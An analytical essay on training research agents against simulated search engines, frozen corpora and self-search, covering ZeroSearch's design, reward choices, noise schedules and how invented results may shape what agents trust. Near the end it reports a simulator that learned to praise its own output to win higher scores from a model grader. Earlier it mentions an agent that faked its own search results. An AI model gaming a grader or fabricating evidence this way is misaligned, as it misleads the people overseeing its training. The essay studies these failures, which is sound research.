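# Simulated search engines and frozen corpora as training environments for research agents

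## What is a search agent, and why train it away from the live web?

A search agent is a language model that issues search queries, reads the results and decides when it has enough information to answer. Search agents grew out of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches documents once and gives them to the model along with the question. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that if those documents lack the needed information, the model has no way to search again. A search agent can search again, but it can also stop too early or believe a bad page. Developers now try to shape this behavior with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

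Training a search agent takes an enormous number of searches, and many developers don't run them on the live web. Some use a stored copy of Wikipedia. Others have a second language model make up the search results, or let the agent write its own from memory. It is unclear what agents trained in these ways learn about when to believe a text.

### One question, two searches

Clara Novello was a nineteenth-century English soprano. Researchers call "What is the place of birth of Clara Novello's father?" a two-hop question because answering it takes two facts, who her father was and where he was born. *ZEROSEARCH* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for training agents on invented search results, includes one trained model's rollout for this question, meaning its complete attempt from first thought to final answer.

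The model starts with a line of reasoning that restates the question. It then writes a query, "place of birth of Clara Novello's father", between a pair of markers, and five snippets come back. One concerns the physicist James Clerk Maxwell and another is a notice about copying rights. The useful one is a scrap of memoir whose writer recalls meeting Coleridge "as Vincent Novello's eldest daughter". The model notes that no snippet gives the birthplace, infers that Clara's father is Vincent Novello, and searches for where he was born. Of the five new snippets, three name London, a fourth gives an address in Oxford Street, and the last is about a different man, Vincent Novello Leigh Hunt, born in Genoa. The model answers "London, England", which matches the answer key. (Sun and colleagues do not state beside the example whether Google or their own simulator supplied the snippets, and it is hard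 to tell from reading them.)

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) runs each rollout with a short loop. The model generates text until it closes the markers around a query or an answer. After a query, the program runs the search, inserts the results between another pair of markers, and lets the model continue from there. After an answer, the rollout ends. If the model has produced neither, the program inserts a first-person statement that the model made a mistake and will rethink. A cap on the number of actions keeps rollouts from running forever. The retrieved text and the model's own reasoning therefore form one continuous stream, separated only by the markers.

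### Scoring the answer and nothing else

To train the agent, developers pose the same question several times and get different rollouts, because generation involves chance. Sun and colleagues sample five rollouts per question, and *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) samples 16. A program then compares each final answer with the answer key. A score that depends only on this comparison is called an outcome reward.

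There are two common ways to compute it. Exact match gives 1 if the answer equals the key, apart from trivial differences such as capital letters, and 0 otherwise. F1 measures the overlap in words:

F1 = 2 × IN / (PN + RN)

Here IN is the number of words the answer shares with the key, PN is the number of words in the answer, and RN is the number in the key. Suppose the key is "London, England". The answer "London" scores 0 under exact match and 2 × 1 / (1 + 2), about 0.67, under F1. "240 Oxford Street, London, England" is just as true and more informative, but its F1 score is lower, at 2 × 2 / (5 + 2), about 0.57. "Genoa, Italy" scores 0 under both metrics.

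The choice of reward has large effects. Song and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with exact match and with F1, then counted how often its answers contained the correct one. Across three sets of multi-hop questions, the average was 39.7% after training on exact match and 60.6% after training on F1, though the two were nearly level on one set. Sun and colleagues also chose F1, reporting that exact match led their model to pad its answers with words that might be right. This is a little puzzling, since a padded answer fails a strict exact match. Song and colleagues saw padding under a looser rule, which gives credit whenever the correct answer appears anywhere in the response, and Sun and colleagues may have seen the same thing.

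Training then uses the scores to update the model. One simple method is to take each rollout's reward, subtract the average for all rollouts on the same question, and divide by their standard deviation. Four rollouts with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 get +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the update makes the text of the first two more probable and that of the last two less probable. If all four succeed or all four fail, the differences are zero and the question has no effect on the update. Qu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LiteResearcher*, therefore try each question eight times beforehand and discard those that their model always or never gets right.

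Three algorithms recur in this literature:

- REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, raises the probability of the words in a rollout in proportion to the reward it earned.
- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adds a second network that predicts the expected reward, and limits how far any single update can move the model.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps that limit, drops the second network and relies on the comparison among siblings.

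In the last of these, credit is coarse. *SearchArt* (Huawei Cloud's Post-Training Team, 2026) uses a close relative of GRPO and gives the full formula, which applies one number to every word the model wrote in the rollout. In the Novello example, the inference from a memoir fragment that "Clara's father is Vincent Novello" would get the same credit as the words "London, England".

A rollout includes passages from the search results, which the model did not write. Training on them would push the model toward reproducing snippets, so developers use loss masking, which computes the update only from the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model generated. Jin and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.431 on seven question sets with masking and 0.343 without it. Sun and colleagues measured a smaller benefit on a 3-billion-parameter model, which scored 36.1% with masking and 34.5%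 without it.

Masking only removes the retrieved words from the training update. They stay in the model's context and affect everything it writes next, so an agent can learn to rely heavily on a retrieved page without being trained to write one.

*PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, September 2026) still uses this recipe, training agents with several rollouts per question, a reward on the final answer only, and masked search results.

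### Why developers leave the live web

The most obvious reason to avoid the live web in training is money. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) calculate in *SearchGym* that one pass through 30,000 questions, with eight rollouts per question and three searches per rollout, takes 720,000 calls to a commercial search service and costs over $500. Longer runs cost far more. Qu and colleagues counted 45.8 million searches and 27.4 million page visits in theirs, and estimate that these would have cost between $59,000 and $243,000 on live services. Their local copy also saved time, since it handles a search or a page fetch in less than 0.2 seconds, while a live search takes about 1.5 seconds and a live page fetch 7.9.

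Live results are also unstable. Huawei's *SearchArt* describes training against live services, where requests fail or hit rate limits, pages change, and advertisements and search-optimized content get in the way. This instability is a serious problem for reinforcement learning because the same behavior can earn a reward one day and none the next. *SearchArt* stores results so that a repeated query returns what it returned before, and strips out the advertisements, so even training on the "live" web can use partly frozen and cleaned results.

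Sun and colleagues also complain that a developer cannot vary the quality of the documents Google returns, but can do so with a simulator. Other researchers cannot repeat an experiment on the live web once it has changed, so the main experiments in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use a mock search service that returns stored, highly relevant documents. When the researchers switched their model to a live engine, its scores on the retrieval-heavy tests dropped, though it still did well on the same tests as before.

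These are good engineering reasons. But an agent would have to encounter the advertisements, search-optimized filler and contradictory pages to learn to discount them. Cleaner training may therefore leave agents less wary, but this is an inference from the design and needs testing.

### Four places to practice

Qu and colleagues sort training environments into live, local and simulated. Self-search makes a fourth.

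On the live web, the agent queries a commercial search engine, as DeepResearcher, a 2025 system, did during training. A frozen corpus is a fixed collection of documents that the agent searches locally; Jin and colleagues use a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. In a simulator, a language model receives the agent's query and writes made-up results. In self-search, the policy model (the model in training) writes both the query and the "retrieved" text from parametric memory, the information stored in its weights.

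| Environment | Who writes the text | Can it be false? | Is the answer sure to be there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live web | Anyone who publishes a page | Yes, sometimes on purpose | No |
| Frozen corpus | Usually Wikipedia's editors, up to a fixed date | Yes, through error or age | No, unless the developer built the corpus around the questions |
| Simulator | A second language model | Yes, since the model invents it | No, though the developer can ask for helpful documents |
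| Self-search | The agent itself | Yes, wherever its memory is wrong | Only if the agent can recall it |

Frozen corpora vary more than their row in the table suggests. Qu and colleagues froze about 32 million real web pages from over a million domains, far broader coverage than an encyclopedia's. Other corpora are invented. Kabra and colleagues use templates to generate articles about fictional people, and derive questions and answers from the same underlying facts, so the articles are always correct within that fictional world. Zhang and colleagues have a language model write articles about invented entities, and keep a link between two entities only if at least five of 15 test queries retrieve the target article, so that an agent can find the evidence by searching.

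In self-search, the model writes its own search results by design. Song and colleagues had earlier seen this behavior during ordinary training, when their model sometimes skipped the query and wrote its own "documents" between the markers reserved for search results. They treated this as cheating and set a penalty for breaking the format.

### Trust, skepticism, calibration and faithfulness

Four words need separating, because an agent can have one of these qualities and lack another.

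Trust is the weight an agent gives to retrieved text when it chooses an answer, and it can be too high or too low. Source skepticism is the habit of adjusting that weight based on how reliable the source is and whether independent sources confirm the text. An agent that disbelieves everything is not skeptical in this sense, because it ignores both. Calibration means that an agent's confidence matches its accuracy, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Faithfulness means that the documents an agent retrieved support what it says.

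An agent that accurately reports a false page is faithful to its source but wrong, and it has shown no skepticism. An agent can also give a correct answer that isn't faithful to its sources, and the Novello rollout is a mild case. The memoirist in the snippet was Vincent Novello's eldest daughter, while Clara, born in 1818, was one of the younger ones, so the snippet was about a sister. Nothing else in the first set of results named Clara's father. The model guessed who he was, perhaps from the surname or from memory. Its final answer is correct, but one of the two facts behind it, though true, is not supported by anything the model had read.

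The second search shows how little skepticism the task required. Two of the snippets give the same house number, 240, on the same street. They may be independent records, or one reference work may have copied the other, which would make them a single piece of evidence. Nothing in the rollout addresses this possibility, and the model had no incentive to address it because the reward would have been the same.

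An agent can just as easily be calibrated without the other skills. For example, if it assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time, it is calibrated even if it has not judged any pages.

### What an outcome reward leaves to chance

A search agent learns to trust retrieved pages when training rewards it for doing so. Suppose a page and the agent's memory disagree, and the page is right with probability *q* and the memory with probability *m*. Always following the page earns an average reward of *q*, and always following memory earns *m*, so training favors the page whenever *q* is larger than *m*. If nearly every relevant page is true, an agent can get almost all the available reward by believing whatever it reads. It could beat both fixed rules only by telling good pages from bad ones, and training rewards this only if it includes both kinds of page and some visible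 sign that separates them.

The reward itself can also be flawed. Zhang and colleagues argue that when a frozen corpus doesn't match the answer key, training punishes correct reasoning and rewards hallucinations (invented facts) that happen to match the key. In *Beyond Pipelines*, a survey of agent training, Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) similarly warn that on the open web, outcome rewards may amplify hallucination by favoring spurious correlations over factual grounding. They offer no experiment to support this.

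Adding terms to the reward does not necessarily teach an agent to evaluate pages. *SearchArt* includes extra terms for well-formed tool calls and a sensible number of turns, but neither depends on how the agent evaluated a page. An earlier stage of the same training comes closer, because a language model selects example rollouts for the agent to imitate, partly by how well the evidence supports them.

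An outcome reward does not score how the agent judges its sources. If the agent learns to trust some kinds of text more than others, it learns this from which texts led to rewards. Which texts lead to rewards depends on who wrote them and how often they were true.

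## How does a language model stand in for a search engine?

ZeroSearch, which Alibaba's Tongyi Lab introduced in May 2025, replaces the search engine with a second language model, called the simulator. The simulator answers each of the agent's queries with five short snippets that look like entries on a Google results page. Sun and colleagues reason that a language model has learned a great deal about the world and can write a relevant document on request, so its output differs from a real results page mainly in style.

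### Training the simulator

The simplest approach is to ask an ordinary model to imitate Google. Sun and colleagues found that the resulting text had a noticeably different style from real results, so they fine-tuned the simulator by training it further on examples. To collect these, they had a language model answer questions with a real search engine and saved each query with the documents it returned. Another model then labeled each document useful if it contained enough information to answer its query, and noisy if not.

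They trained three simulators this way, from versions of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 model with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. One word in the prompt, "useful" or "noisy", determines which kind of document the simulator writes. The rest of the prompt instructs the model to act as the Google search engine and write five documents of about 30 words each. It also includes the agent's query, the question the agent is trying to answer, and the correct answer.

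The training examples published in the *SimulationTuning dataset* look convincingly like search results. Snippets start and stop mid-sentence, and one is a fragment of a sports table. But they have no web address or publisher name, so an agent can't learn from them that some sites deserve less trust than others. The team's *SimulationTuning wiki dataset* pairs the same instruction with much longer, Wikipedia-style passages, although the prompt still asks for 30 words.

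The simulator does not change once the agent's training begins. The agent practices on two public question sets, Natural Questions (questions that people typed into Google) and the multi-hop set HotpotQA. It receives the F1 reward for its final answer.

### The correct answer is in the prompt

Sun and colleagues put the question and answer into the prompt to make up for gaps in the simulator's knowledge. A small model may not recall who came second in the 2018 Tour de France, but it can write a snippet naming Tom Dumoulin if the prompt gives his name.

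When a simulated snippet names an answer to the question, that answer usually matches the answer key, so the agent earns a reward for repeating it. On the live web, a page can contradict the answer key because either the page or the key is wrong.

Wrong and outdated answer keys are easy to find in the training examples. One question asks who joined the US Department of Defense in developing the internet, and the listed answer is "1960s". Another asks when the new Honda Civic came out, with the answer "mid-2017", but the real search results saved with it are about the 2025 and 2026 models. An agent training on live results would lose reward for relying on those pages. A simulator can instead write pages that agree with the key, which removes the mismatch that Zhang and colleagues warn about. This also leaves few cases in which the agent loses reward for relying on a page.

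The prompt may also make multi-hop questions too easy. An agent working on the Novello question might ask only who Clara's father was. The simulator has "London, England" in its prompt and could include it in the reply, so the agent would not need the second search. Sun and colleagues do not report how often this happens.

### The noise schedule

Before each search, the training program has to choose between useful and noisy results. It does so by chance, and the chance of noise rises during training. Sun and colleagues call this a curriculum, since the agent starts with easy material and moves on to harder material. The probability of noise at step *i* is

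p_i = p_s + ((b^(i/m) − 1)/(b − 1)) × (p_e − p_s)

where p_s is the probability at the start, p_e the probability at the end, m the total number of steps, and b a constant that sets how sharply the curve bends. The default for b is 4. In the setting for 7-billion-parameter agents, noise goes from 0 to 0.75 over 200 steps. Halfway through, i/m is 0.5 and 4^0.5 is 2, so the fraction is (2 − 1)/(4 − 1), or one third, and the probability is 0.25. Most of the increase comes late.

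Smaller agents get a gentler schedule. The table shows the formula's values for all three settings, and the last row gives the average over the whole run.

| Training step | Qwen 7B | Qwen 3B | LLaMA 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 150 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

(LLaMA is Meta's family of open-weight models.) The 3-billion-parameter Qwen agent therefore gets useful results about nine times out of ten.

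This kind of noise makes searching again worthwhile. If the program draws independently for each search, a 7B agent at the end of training has a 25% chance of getting useful results from one search and a 58% chance of getting them at least once in three searches.

On the real web, though, bad results often come from a bad query. In one training example, the question is about the film producer with the most Academy Awards, Walt Disney, but the query names the director William Wyler and returns useless results. An agent that gets bad results from Google should consider whether its query was wrong. ZeroSearch switches to noise regardless of the query, so repeating a good query can work as well as repairing a bad one. The simulator's output still depends on the query, so a poor query may also lead to poor results.

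### Results on real Google searches

Sun and colleagues tested every agent on Google, including those that had never used it in training. The tests cover seven question sets and count exact matches. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen base model (one without prior training to follow instructions), the averages were:

| Who wrote the search results in training | Prompt only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
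| 3B simulator | 28.71 | 32.44 |
| 7B simulator | 29.74 | 33.06 |
| 14B simulator | 31.12 | 33.97 |
| Real pages, through Google | 32.47 | |

Fine-tuning the simulator added about three points at every size. Even the smallest fine-tuned simulator produced an agent as good as the one trained on Google, although the Google-trained agent had the advantage of being tested in the environment where it had trained.

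Searching matters for these scores. An agent of the same size that learned to reason through reinforcement learning but had no search tool averaged 19.39.

The remaining comparisons are with Search-R1, Jin and colleagues' method, which Sun and colleagues ran on Google. ZeroSearch averaged 38.61 to Search-R1's 38.00 with a 7-billion-parameter base model, and 40.54 to 39.24 with the instruction-tuned version. With the instruction-tuned LLaMA model, however, Search-R1 was slightly ahead, at 31.35 to 31.19, which contradicts Sun and colleagues' conclusion that ZeroSearch "consistently outperforms all baseline methods".

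Another of ZeroSearch's wins looks doubtful. The instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter Qwen agent averaged 33.02 under ZeroSearch and 32.28 under Search-R1. But the ZeroSearch average includes a score of 66.19 on Natural Questions, where every other agent trained to search in the main comparison scores between 40 and 44. That score may be a misprint or a scoring error. On the other six sets, Search-R1 has the higher average, 30.9 against 27.5.

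Gaps of one or two points are hard to interpret because Sun and colleagues do not state how many questions they used or whether they repeated any training run. For the untrained baselines, scores on six of the sets are all multiples of 0.2, which fits 500 questions per set, and scores on the seventh, Bamboogle, are multiples of 0.8, which fits 125. With tests of that size, chance variation in the choice of questions gives each seven-set average a standard error of about 0.85 points. For the difference between two agents, the standard error is about 1.2 points, or somewhat less because both answer the same questions. The 14B simulator's 1.5-point lead over Google is therefore suggestive, more so because it leads on all seven sets. The 0.6-point lead with the 7B base model is well within the error, and there Search-R1 wins on two of the sets.

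Those error estimates leave out the variation between training runs, which can be considerable in reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues report some indirect evidence of it. Changing the training algorithm from GRPO to PPO raised the average by 0.2 points for one model and lowered it by 1.2 for another. What seems to be the same LLaMA agent also scores 35.26 in the main results and 36.07 in the test of loss masking.

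The results also differ between versions of the paper. Another version gives 34.47 for the 14B simulator, 33.53 for the 7B one and 32.81 for Google, which keeps the same order but raises the scores by about half a point. For the 7B base model it gives 40.93 against 39.51 for Search-R1, more than doubling the lead. A lead that changes this much between versions can't support fine distinctions. The evidence does support the more modest claim that, for short factual questions, practicing on a good simulator prepares an agent for Google about as well as practicing on Google does.

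The training reward curves for ZeroSearch and Search-R1 are harder to interpret because they come from different environments, one of which has the answer key in its prompt. ZeroSearch starts with a lower reward than Search-R1, then overtakes it and fluctuates less, but a higher reward does not necessarily mean a better agent.

### What it costs

Sun and colleagues estimate that one run of about 64,000 searches over 12 hours costs $586.70 for Google results, or $70.80 to rent the four graphics processors that run the 14B simulator. The 3B simulator needs only one processor and costs $17.70.

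The estimated number of searches seems low. Each of the 200 training steps uses 64 questions with five rollouts each, or 64,000 rollouts in total, so the estimate assumes only one search per rollout. Two-hop questions usually need two. Doubling the searches would double the Google bill, but the simulator could handle some of the extra searches on processors that are idle for part of each step. The real saving may therefore be larger than the estimate, though the estimate leaves out the one-time cost of building the simulator.

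### Does the rising noise help?

To test the curriculum, Sun and colleagues reversed it, starting with more noise and ending with less. The 3B base model averaged 33.97 with the normal order and 32.89 with the reverse. The instruction-tuned model had a much bigger gap, 33.02 against 28.12, but most of it comes from the unusual Natural Questions score. Without Natural Questions, the averages are 27.5 and 26.1.

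Both gaps favor the normal order but are small enough to be due to chance. The reversed run may also have contained more noise overall. If Sun and colleagues swapped the starting and final probabilities in their formula, the average noise for a 3B agent would rise from 0.10 to 0.15, because the curve stays near its starting value for most of the run.

The other version of the paper instead compares the curriculum with a constant noise probability of 0.5. The curriculum scores 34.47 and the constant probability scores 32.59. But the 3B curriculum ends at 0.25, so the constant-noise agent got at least twice as much noise at every step and about five times as much overall. It may have done worse because it saw too few useful results, not because of the order of the noise. A fair test would hold the total amount of noise fixed and vary only the order. Adding a run with no noise could also show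 whether the agent benefits from noise at all.

In their survey of search agents, Lin and colleagues credit the curriculum with "compelling agents to develop more resilient strategies". These tests measure accuracy on ordinary Google results rather than resilience directly, and no agent had to cope with a page written to persuade it of something false.

### Noisy does not mean misleading

The judge in ZeroSearch labels documents only by whether they contain enough information to answer the query, so a "noisy" document need not be false. The word could still suggest that agents practice on false information, and Sun and colleagues encourage this reading in their introduction, where they distinguish documents that lead to correct answers from documents that lead to incorrect ones. On the ZeroSearch project page, they attribute the advantage of larger simulators to a better ability to separate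 relevant from irrelevant documents, which fits the labeling rule.

The samples fit it too. For the question of who came second in the 2018 Tour de France, the 14B simulator's noisy results mention the prize money for second place, a time gap, and a cyclist who came second decades earlier. For a question about the sequel to Caleb Carr's novel *The Alienist*, they describe the original novel and its television adaptation. A reader could believe every word about *The Alienist* and still have no idea what the sequel is called. (The useful results have factual errors of their own.)

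The simulator's training examples follow the same pattern. Of the first 20 in the *SimulationTuning dataset*, 14 are labeled noisy. Twelve of these lack the answer, usually because the snippets are off topic or leave out the needed fact. The other two contain it. In one of them, the question asks which show a Russian dancer appeared on, and the snippets name *Strictly Come Dancing*, the correct answer, several times. They may have been labeled noisy because the judge compared documents with queries, and the query had asked about a different show, *Dancing on Ice*.

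None of the 14 sets of snippets directly states a wrong answer to its question. The closest is a set about the television series *Empire*. The question asks when episode 18 of season 4 aired, but the snippets give a date for episode 18 of season 6. An agent that overlooks the season would answer wrongly, so the example gives some practice in careful reading, though not in doubting a source, because the snippets are accurate.

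A misleading document, by contrast, supports a wrong answer. The table shows how each kind of document would affect an agent that believes everything it reads. The misleading example is made up for comparison.

| Document | What it might contain for the Tour de France question | What a fully trusting agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | Tom Dumoulin finished second | Answers "Tom Dumoulin" and earns the reward |
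| Noisy | The rider in second place wins a cash prize | Finds no name to copy, so it searches again or guesses |
| Misleading | Chris Froome finished second | Answers "Chris Froome" and earns nothing |

Trusting documents hurts an agent only when they are misleading. With noisy documents, a trusting agent can do as well as a skeptical one, since both need to notice that the answer is missing and keep looking. That skill is valuable, because an agent without it might stop at the first page of results and guess. But rejecting a claim that is on the page is a different skill, and the reward in ZeroSearch gives an agent little reason to learn it.

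The prompt makes it even rarer for an agent to have to decide which of two conflicting snippets to believe. It specifies either five useful documents or five noisy ones, never a mixture in which one snippet contradicts another. Contradictions can still arise by accident, and the useful sets often include irrelevant snippets.

One could easily add a third word to the prompt that tells the simulator to write misleading documents as well. Because the simulator already has the correct answer, it could leave that answer out and support a wrong one. Sun and colleagues used their control over the snippets to vary how much information the agent gets, but not whether it was true.

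### What later simulators changed

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys a broader family of models, which it calls text world models. Such a model takes the current situation and an agent's action, and predicts the text the agent would see next, such as a web page or the output of a program. The survey reports that models can predict the next state of simple text games with about 99% accuracy. Search is harder to score because many different sets of results could reasonably answer the same query. ZeroSearch avoids this problem by judging its simulator only by how well agents perform after training with it.

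Some successors cover more tools. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *GTM* that ZeroSearch handles only web search. Their simulator has only 1.5 billion parameters but imitates over 20,000 tools, from finance to medicine, using a written description of each. It also returns error messages when an agent makes a faulty call, such as one that omits a required detail. A language model screened the simulator's training data, checking that each simulated reply was consistent and suited the request. These checks can show that a reply is plausible, but they don't compare it with the real world.

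Others try to keep the simulator from contradicting itself. The ZeroSearch prompt contains no record of earlier searches, so an agent that repeats a query may get a different answer. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) describes a simulator whose prompt includes past calls and replies, so it can answer equivalent calls the same way. This makes the reward less random, but if the simulator invents a false fact, a second search will tend to confirm it. Zhang and colleagues consider improvised results often insufficient for long, complex tasks, so they instead use their fixed set of invented articles, which agree with one another.

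A broader successor, the Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), simulates seven kinds of environment, including search, computer terminals and Android phones. It learned from over 10 million records of agents interacting with real environments, and part of its training rewards it for matching what the real environment returned. Developers can also instruct it in plain language, for example to hide the answer from the search results or return only part of the information, so that the agent has to take more steps. The Qwen Team reports larger gains from training agents with a simulator that can be instructed this way than from training in real environments alone, and attributes this to being able to target an agent's weaknesses. The paper's search examples withhold information, as ZeroSearch's noise does, but similar instructions could presumably make the simulator produce convincing falsehoods.

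*WebSailor-V2*, another system in Lin and colleagues' survey, uses a simulator to test algorithms quickly and then trains the final agent in a carefully managed real environment, so the finished agent has at least worked with real pages.

*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), which uses an 8-billion-parameter model to simulate both the tools and the user, argues that it mostly does not matter whether the simulated results are true. If an agent is learning to use a weather service, the real temperature in Seattle matters less than whether the agent picks the right tool, asks about the right city and date, and reports what the tool returns. The paper cites ZeroSearch's results in support.

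The argument is sound for the skills it lists. An agent can learn to ask a weather service about Seattle even if the forecast it gets back is made up. But one of the listed skills is answering consistently with whatever the tool returned. People normally have good reason to believe a weather service, whereas a search engine returns pages by strangers, some of whom are mistaken or lying. Rewarding an agent for repeating what a tool returns, whether or not it is true, could therefore teach a habit that is dangerous on the web. ZeroSearch's scores cannot rule this out, because they come from questions for which ordinary Google results are mostly reliable.

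In *Seer* (2026), an agent working on a question imagines the likely results of several possible searches and uses them to choose which search to run. The real results then replace the imagined ones, so the agent continues from a record that contains only real observations. In ZeroSearch, by contrast, the simulated snippets stay in the agent's context, and during training they are its only evidence apart from its own memory.

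## What happens when invented search results serve as evidence?

A simulated search engine generates its results from what a model learned in training, whereas a real one returns pages that people had already written. When the agent answers correctly using the simulated results, training makes it more likely to interpret later results the same way. The agent is learning to treat another model's output as evidence, and the answer key is the only outside check on errors. The key covers one fact per question, so everything else in the results can be false without changing the reward.

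### Errors in ZeroSearch's own samples

Sun and colleagues publish five useful and five noisy simulated snippets for each of two questions to show how much better the useful ones are. For the question of who came second in the 2018 Tour de France, one useful snippet correctly names Tom Dumoulin but wrongly puts Geraint Thomas, Jakob Fuglsang and Romain Bardet in third, fourth and fifth. Thomas won the race, and those places went to Chris Froome, Primož Roglič and Steven Kruijswijk.

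The one correct placing in the list is the one that the prompt gave to the simulator. It had to supply the other three itself and got them all wrong. The other snippets have similar problems:

| Claim in a simulated snippet | Type of result | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Étienne Thobois led the 2018 Tour as its new president | Useful | Christian Prudhomme had directed the race since 2007 |
| The final time trial was 28.6 km long | Useful | It was 31 km |
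| *The Angel of Darkness* is a 1994 novel | Useful | It came out in 1997; the book it follows, *The Alienist*, came out in 1994 |
| *The Alienist* was Caleb Carr's first novel | Useful | He had published another in 1980 |
| A gap of 1 minute 47 seconds to second place is the largest in Tour history | Noisy | Fausto Coppi won by over 28 minutes in 1952 |
| The alienist in the story is John Corrigan | Noisy | He is Laszlo Kreizler |

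Real web pages also contain mistakes, and one could easily call *The Alienist* a first novel. A cycling site seems less likely to list the winner of the Tour in third place.

None of these errors affects the reward. An agent that copies "Tom Dumoulin" from the faulty list gets the full reward. Suppose another agent knows that Thomas won, distrusts the list and runs a second search to confirm who came second. It can earn no more than the first agent, and the extra search gives it another chance to go wrong.

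We can't estimate how often simulators make such mistakes from twenty snippets that the developers picked themselves. The cause is fairly clear, though, and giving the generator source passages is a partial remedy. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) generate documents to test how agents cope with bad evidence. When they want an accurate document, they supply the source passages along with the query, and they report that this reduces accidental errors in dates and places. For questions from HotpotQA, the passages are the Wikipedia paragraphs supplied with the dataset. ZeroSearch also trains on HotpotQA, so its developers could have done the same for part of their training.

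Someone still has to check the generated documents. Three people reviewed 50 of them, some deliberately false, and their judgments of factuality matched the intended label 85.5% of the time. Some of the false statements were obvious to a reader who knew the topic but plausible to anyone else.

### What could an agent learn from false text?

The simplest worry is that the agent memorizes the false statements. Loss masking blocks the most direct way, because the training update skips the words in the snippets. In the masking test by Sun and colleagues, the agent averaged 36.07 with masking and 34.53 without it. The masked agent led on five question sets and tied on the other two. But the test counted only correct answers, so it doesn't show whether the unmasked agent memorized the claim that Thomas finished third.

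Masking isn't a complete barrier either, because the update still includes the agent's own reasoning, and agents often repeat what they have just read. In the two rollouts that Sun and colleagues print, every reasoning step after a set of results begins with "Based on the search results". If an agent copies a false detail into its reasoning and then answers correctly, training makes those words more likely too. The effect may be small, because the agent learns to write the words when a snippet containing them is in its context and may never repeat them without it. This is an inference from how the update works, and the masking experiment doesn't test it.

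The agent could also learn a reading habit, such as accepting any name that appears in the right kind of sentence. This seems to me more serious, and masking doesn't prevent it, because the habit is in what the agent writes after reading. ZeroSearch's published results don't measure it, because the tests use ordinary Google results.

Some direct evidence supports the third possibility, that invented results teach an agent which actions are useful. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team trained one agent on a live search engine and another on a simulator instructed to "tease information without fully answering". Both agents cut their searches from about five per question to about 3.5. But the agent in the simulator went from opening 2.5 full pages per question to four, while the agent on the live web dropped to 1.5, because real snippets often contained enough information. Both changes appeared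 within 60 training steps. The simulator's style clearly shaped what the agent did, so it is plausible that a simulator could also shape what an agent believes.

### Why believing the results pays

Because ZeroSearch's simulator knows the correct answer, the agent's best policy is to adopt whatever answer the results state.

A rough calculation shows how strong this incentive is. Let *p* be the probability that a search returns noisy results, and let *w* be the share of noisy sets that state a wrong answer. Assume that useful sets always state the right answer, which Sun and colleagues say their samples do consistently, and that noisy sets never do. The probability that a stated answer is right is then

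(1 − p) / ((1 − p) + p × w)

None of the 14 noisy training examples discussed earlier directly states a wrong answer. With so few examples, the true share of noisy examples that do could be as high as about 20%. The table uses the noise levels for a 7-billion-parameter agent, which average 0.29 over the run and reach 0.75 at the end.

| Noisy sets that state a wrong answer | Stated answer is right, average noise | Stated answer is right, final noise |
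|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 98% | 87% |
| 20% | 92% | 63% |

Instead of adopting the stated answer, an agent could rely on memory. A Qwen agent of the same size, trained to reason without a search tool, correctly answered 27.6% of test questions on Natural Questions and 21.0% on HotpotQA, the two datasets that supply ZeroSearch's training questions. Even in the table's worst case, adopting the stated answer works more than twice as often as relying on memory.

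On two-hop questions, training may reward the agent for trusting search results even when one of them is false. Suppose the simulator names the wrong man as Clara Novello's father. The agent then searches for that man's birthplace, and the simulator, which still has the correct answer, "London, England", in its prompt, writes that he was born in London. The agent answers correctly and earns the full reward, even though one step in its reasoning was false. On the real web, the wrong father would usually have led to the wrong city. Sun and colleagues don't report whether this happens in their training, but nothing in the prompt prevents it. The Qwen Team's simulator also receives the answer to each search question, along with an instruction not to leak it. In the reasoning the team published, the simulator identifies queries unrelated to the answer and keeps the answer out of the results.

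### Objections to the closed-loop argument

As the table shows, noisy results only weaken the connection between what the agent reads and what is right if they state wrong answers instead of leaving the answer out.

A better objection is that ZeroSearch bases the agent's reward on answer keys from existing question sets, so the agent loses the reward if the simulator's results lead it to a wrong final answer. Kabra and colleagues warn that environments made by language models can produce "hallucinated rewards", and their comparison of training environments lists ZeroSearch as "LLM-judged". That label fits the way a model sorted the simulator's training examples into useful and noisy, but not the way the agent is rewarded.

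In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o4-mini simulates the agent's tools and then judges whether the agent succeeded. In one example, an agent looks up an airline customer, and the simulator makes up an email address, a date of birth and a credit card. Training this way can still help. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent improved from 42.6% to 49.6% on a separate test of office tasks. But if the simulator judges success by the wrong standard, nothing in the training corrects the error.

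Model judges can also be manipulated. The Qwen Team found that its simulator had begun, during training, to praise its own output with phrases such as "operation completed successfully" to get higher scores from the model that graded it. One of the team's remedies was to base a tenth of the reward on fixed rules that praise could not influence. ZeroSearch's answer key provides a similar safeguard.

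Checking against an answer key catches errors only in the agent's final answer, and only when the key is right. If the key is wrong and the simulator writes documents to fit it, the agent learns to accept a false answer.

The objection I find hardest to answer is that live search engines also mostly return pages that agree.

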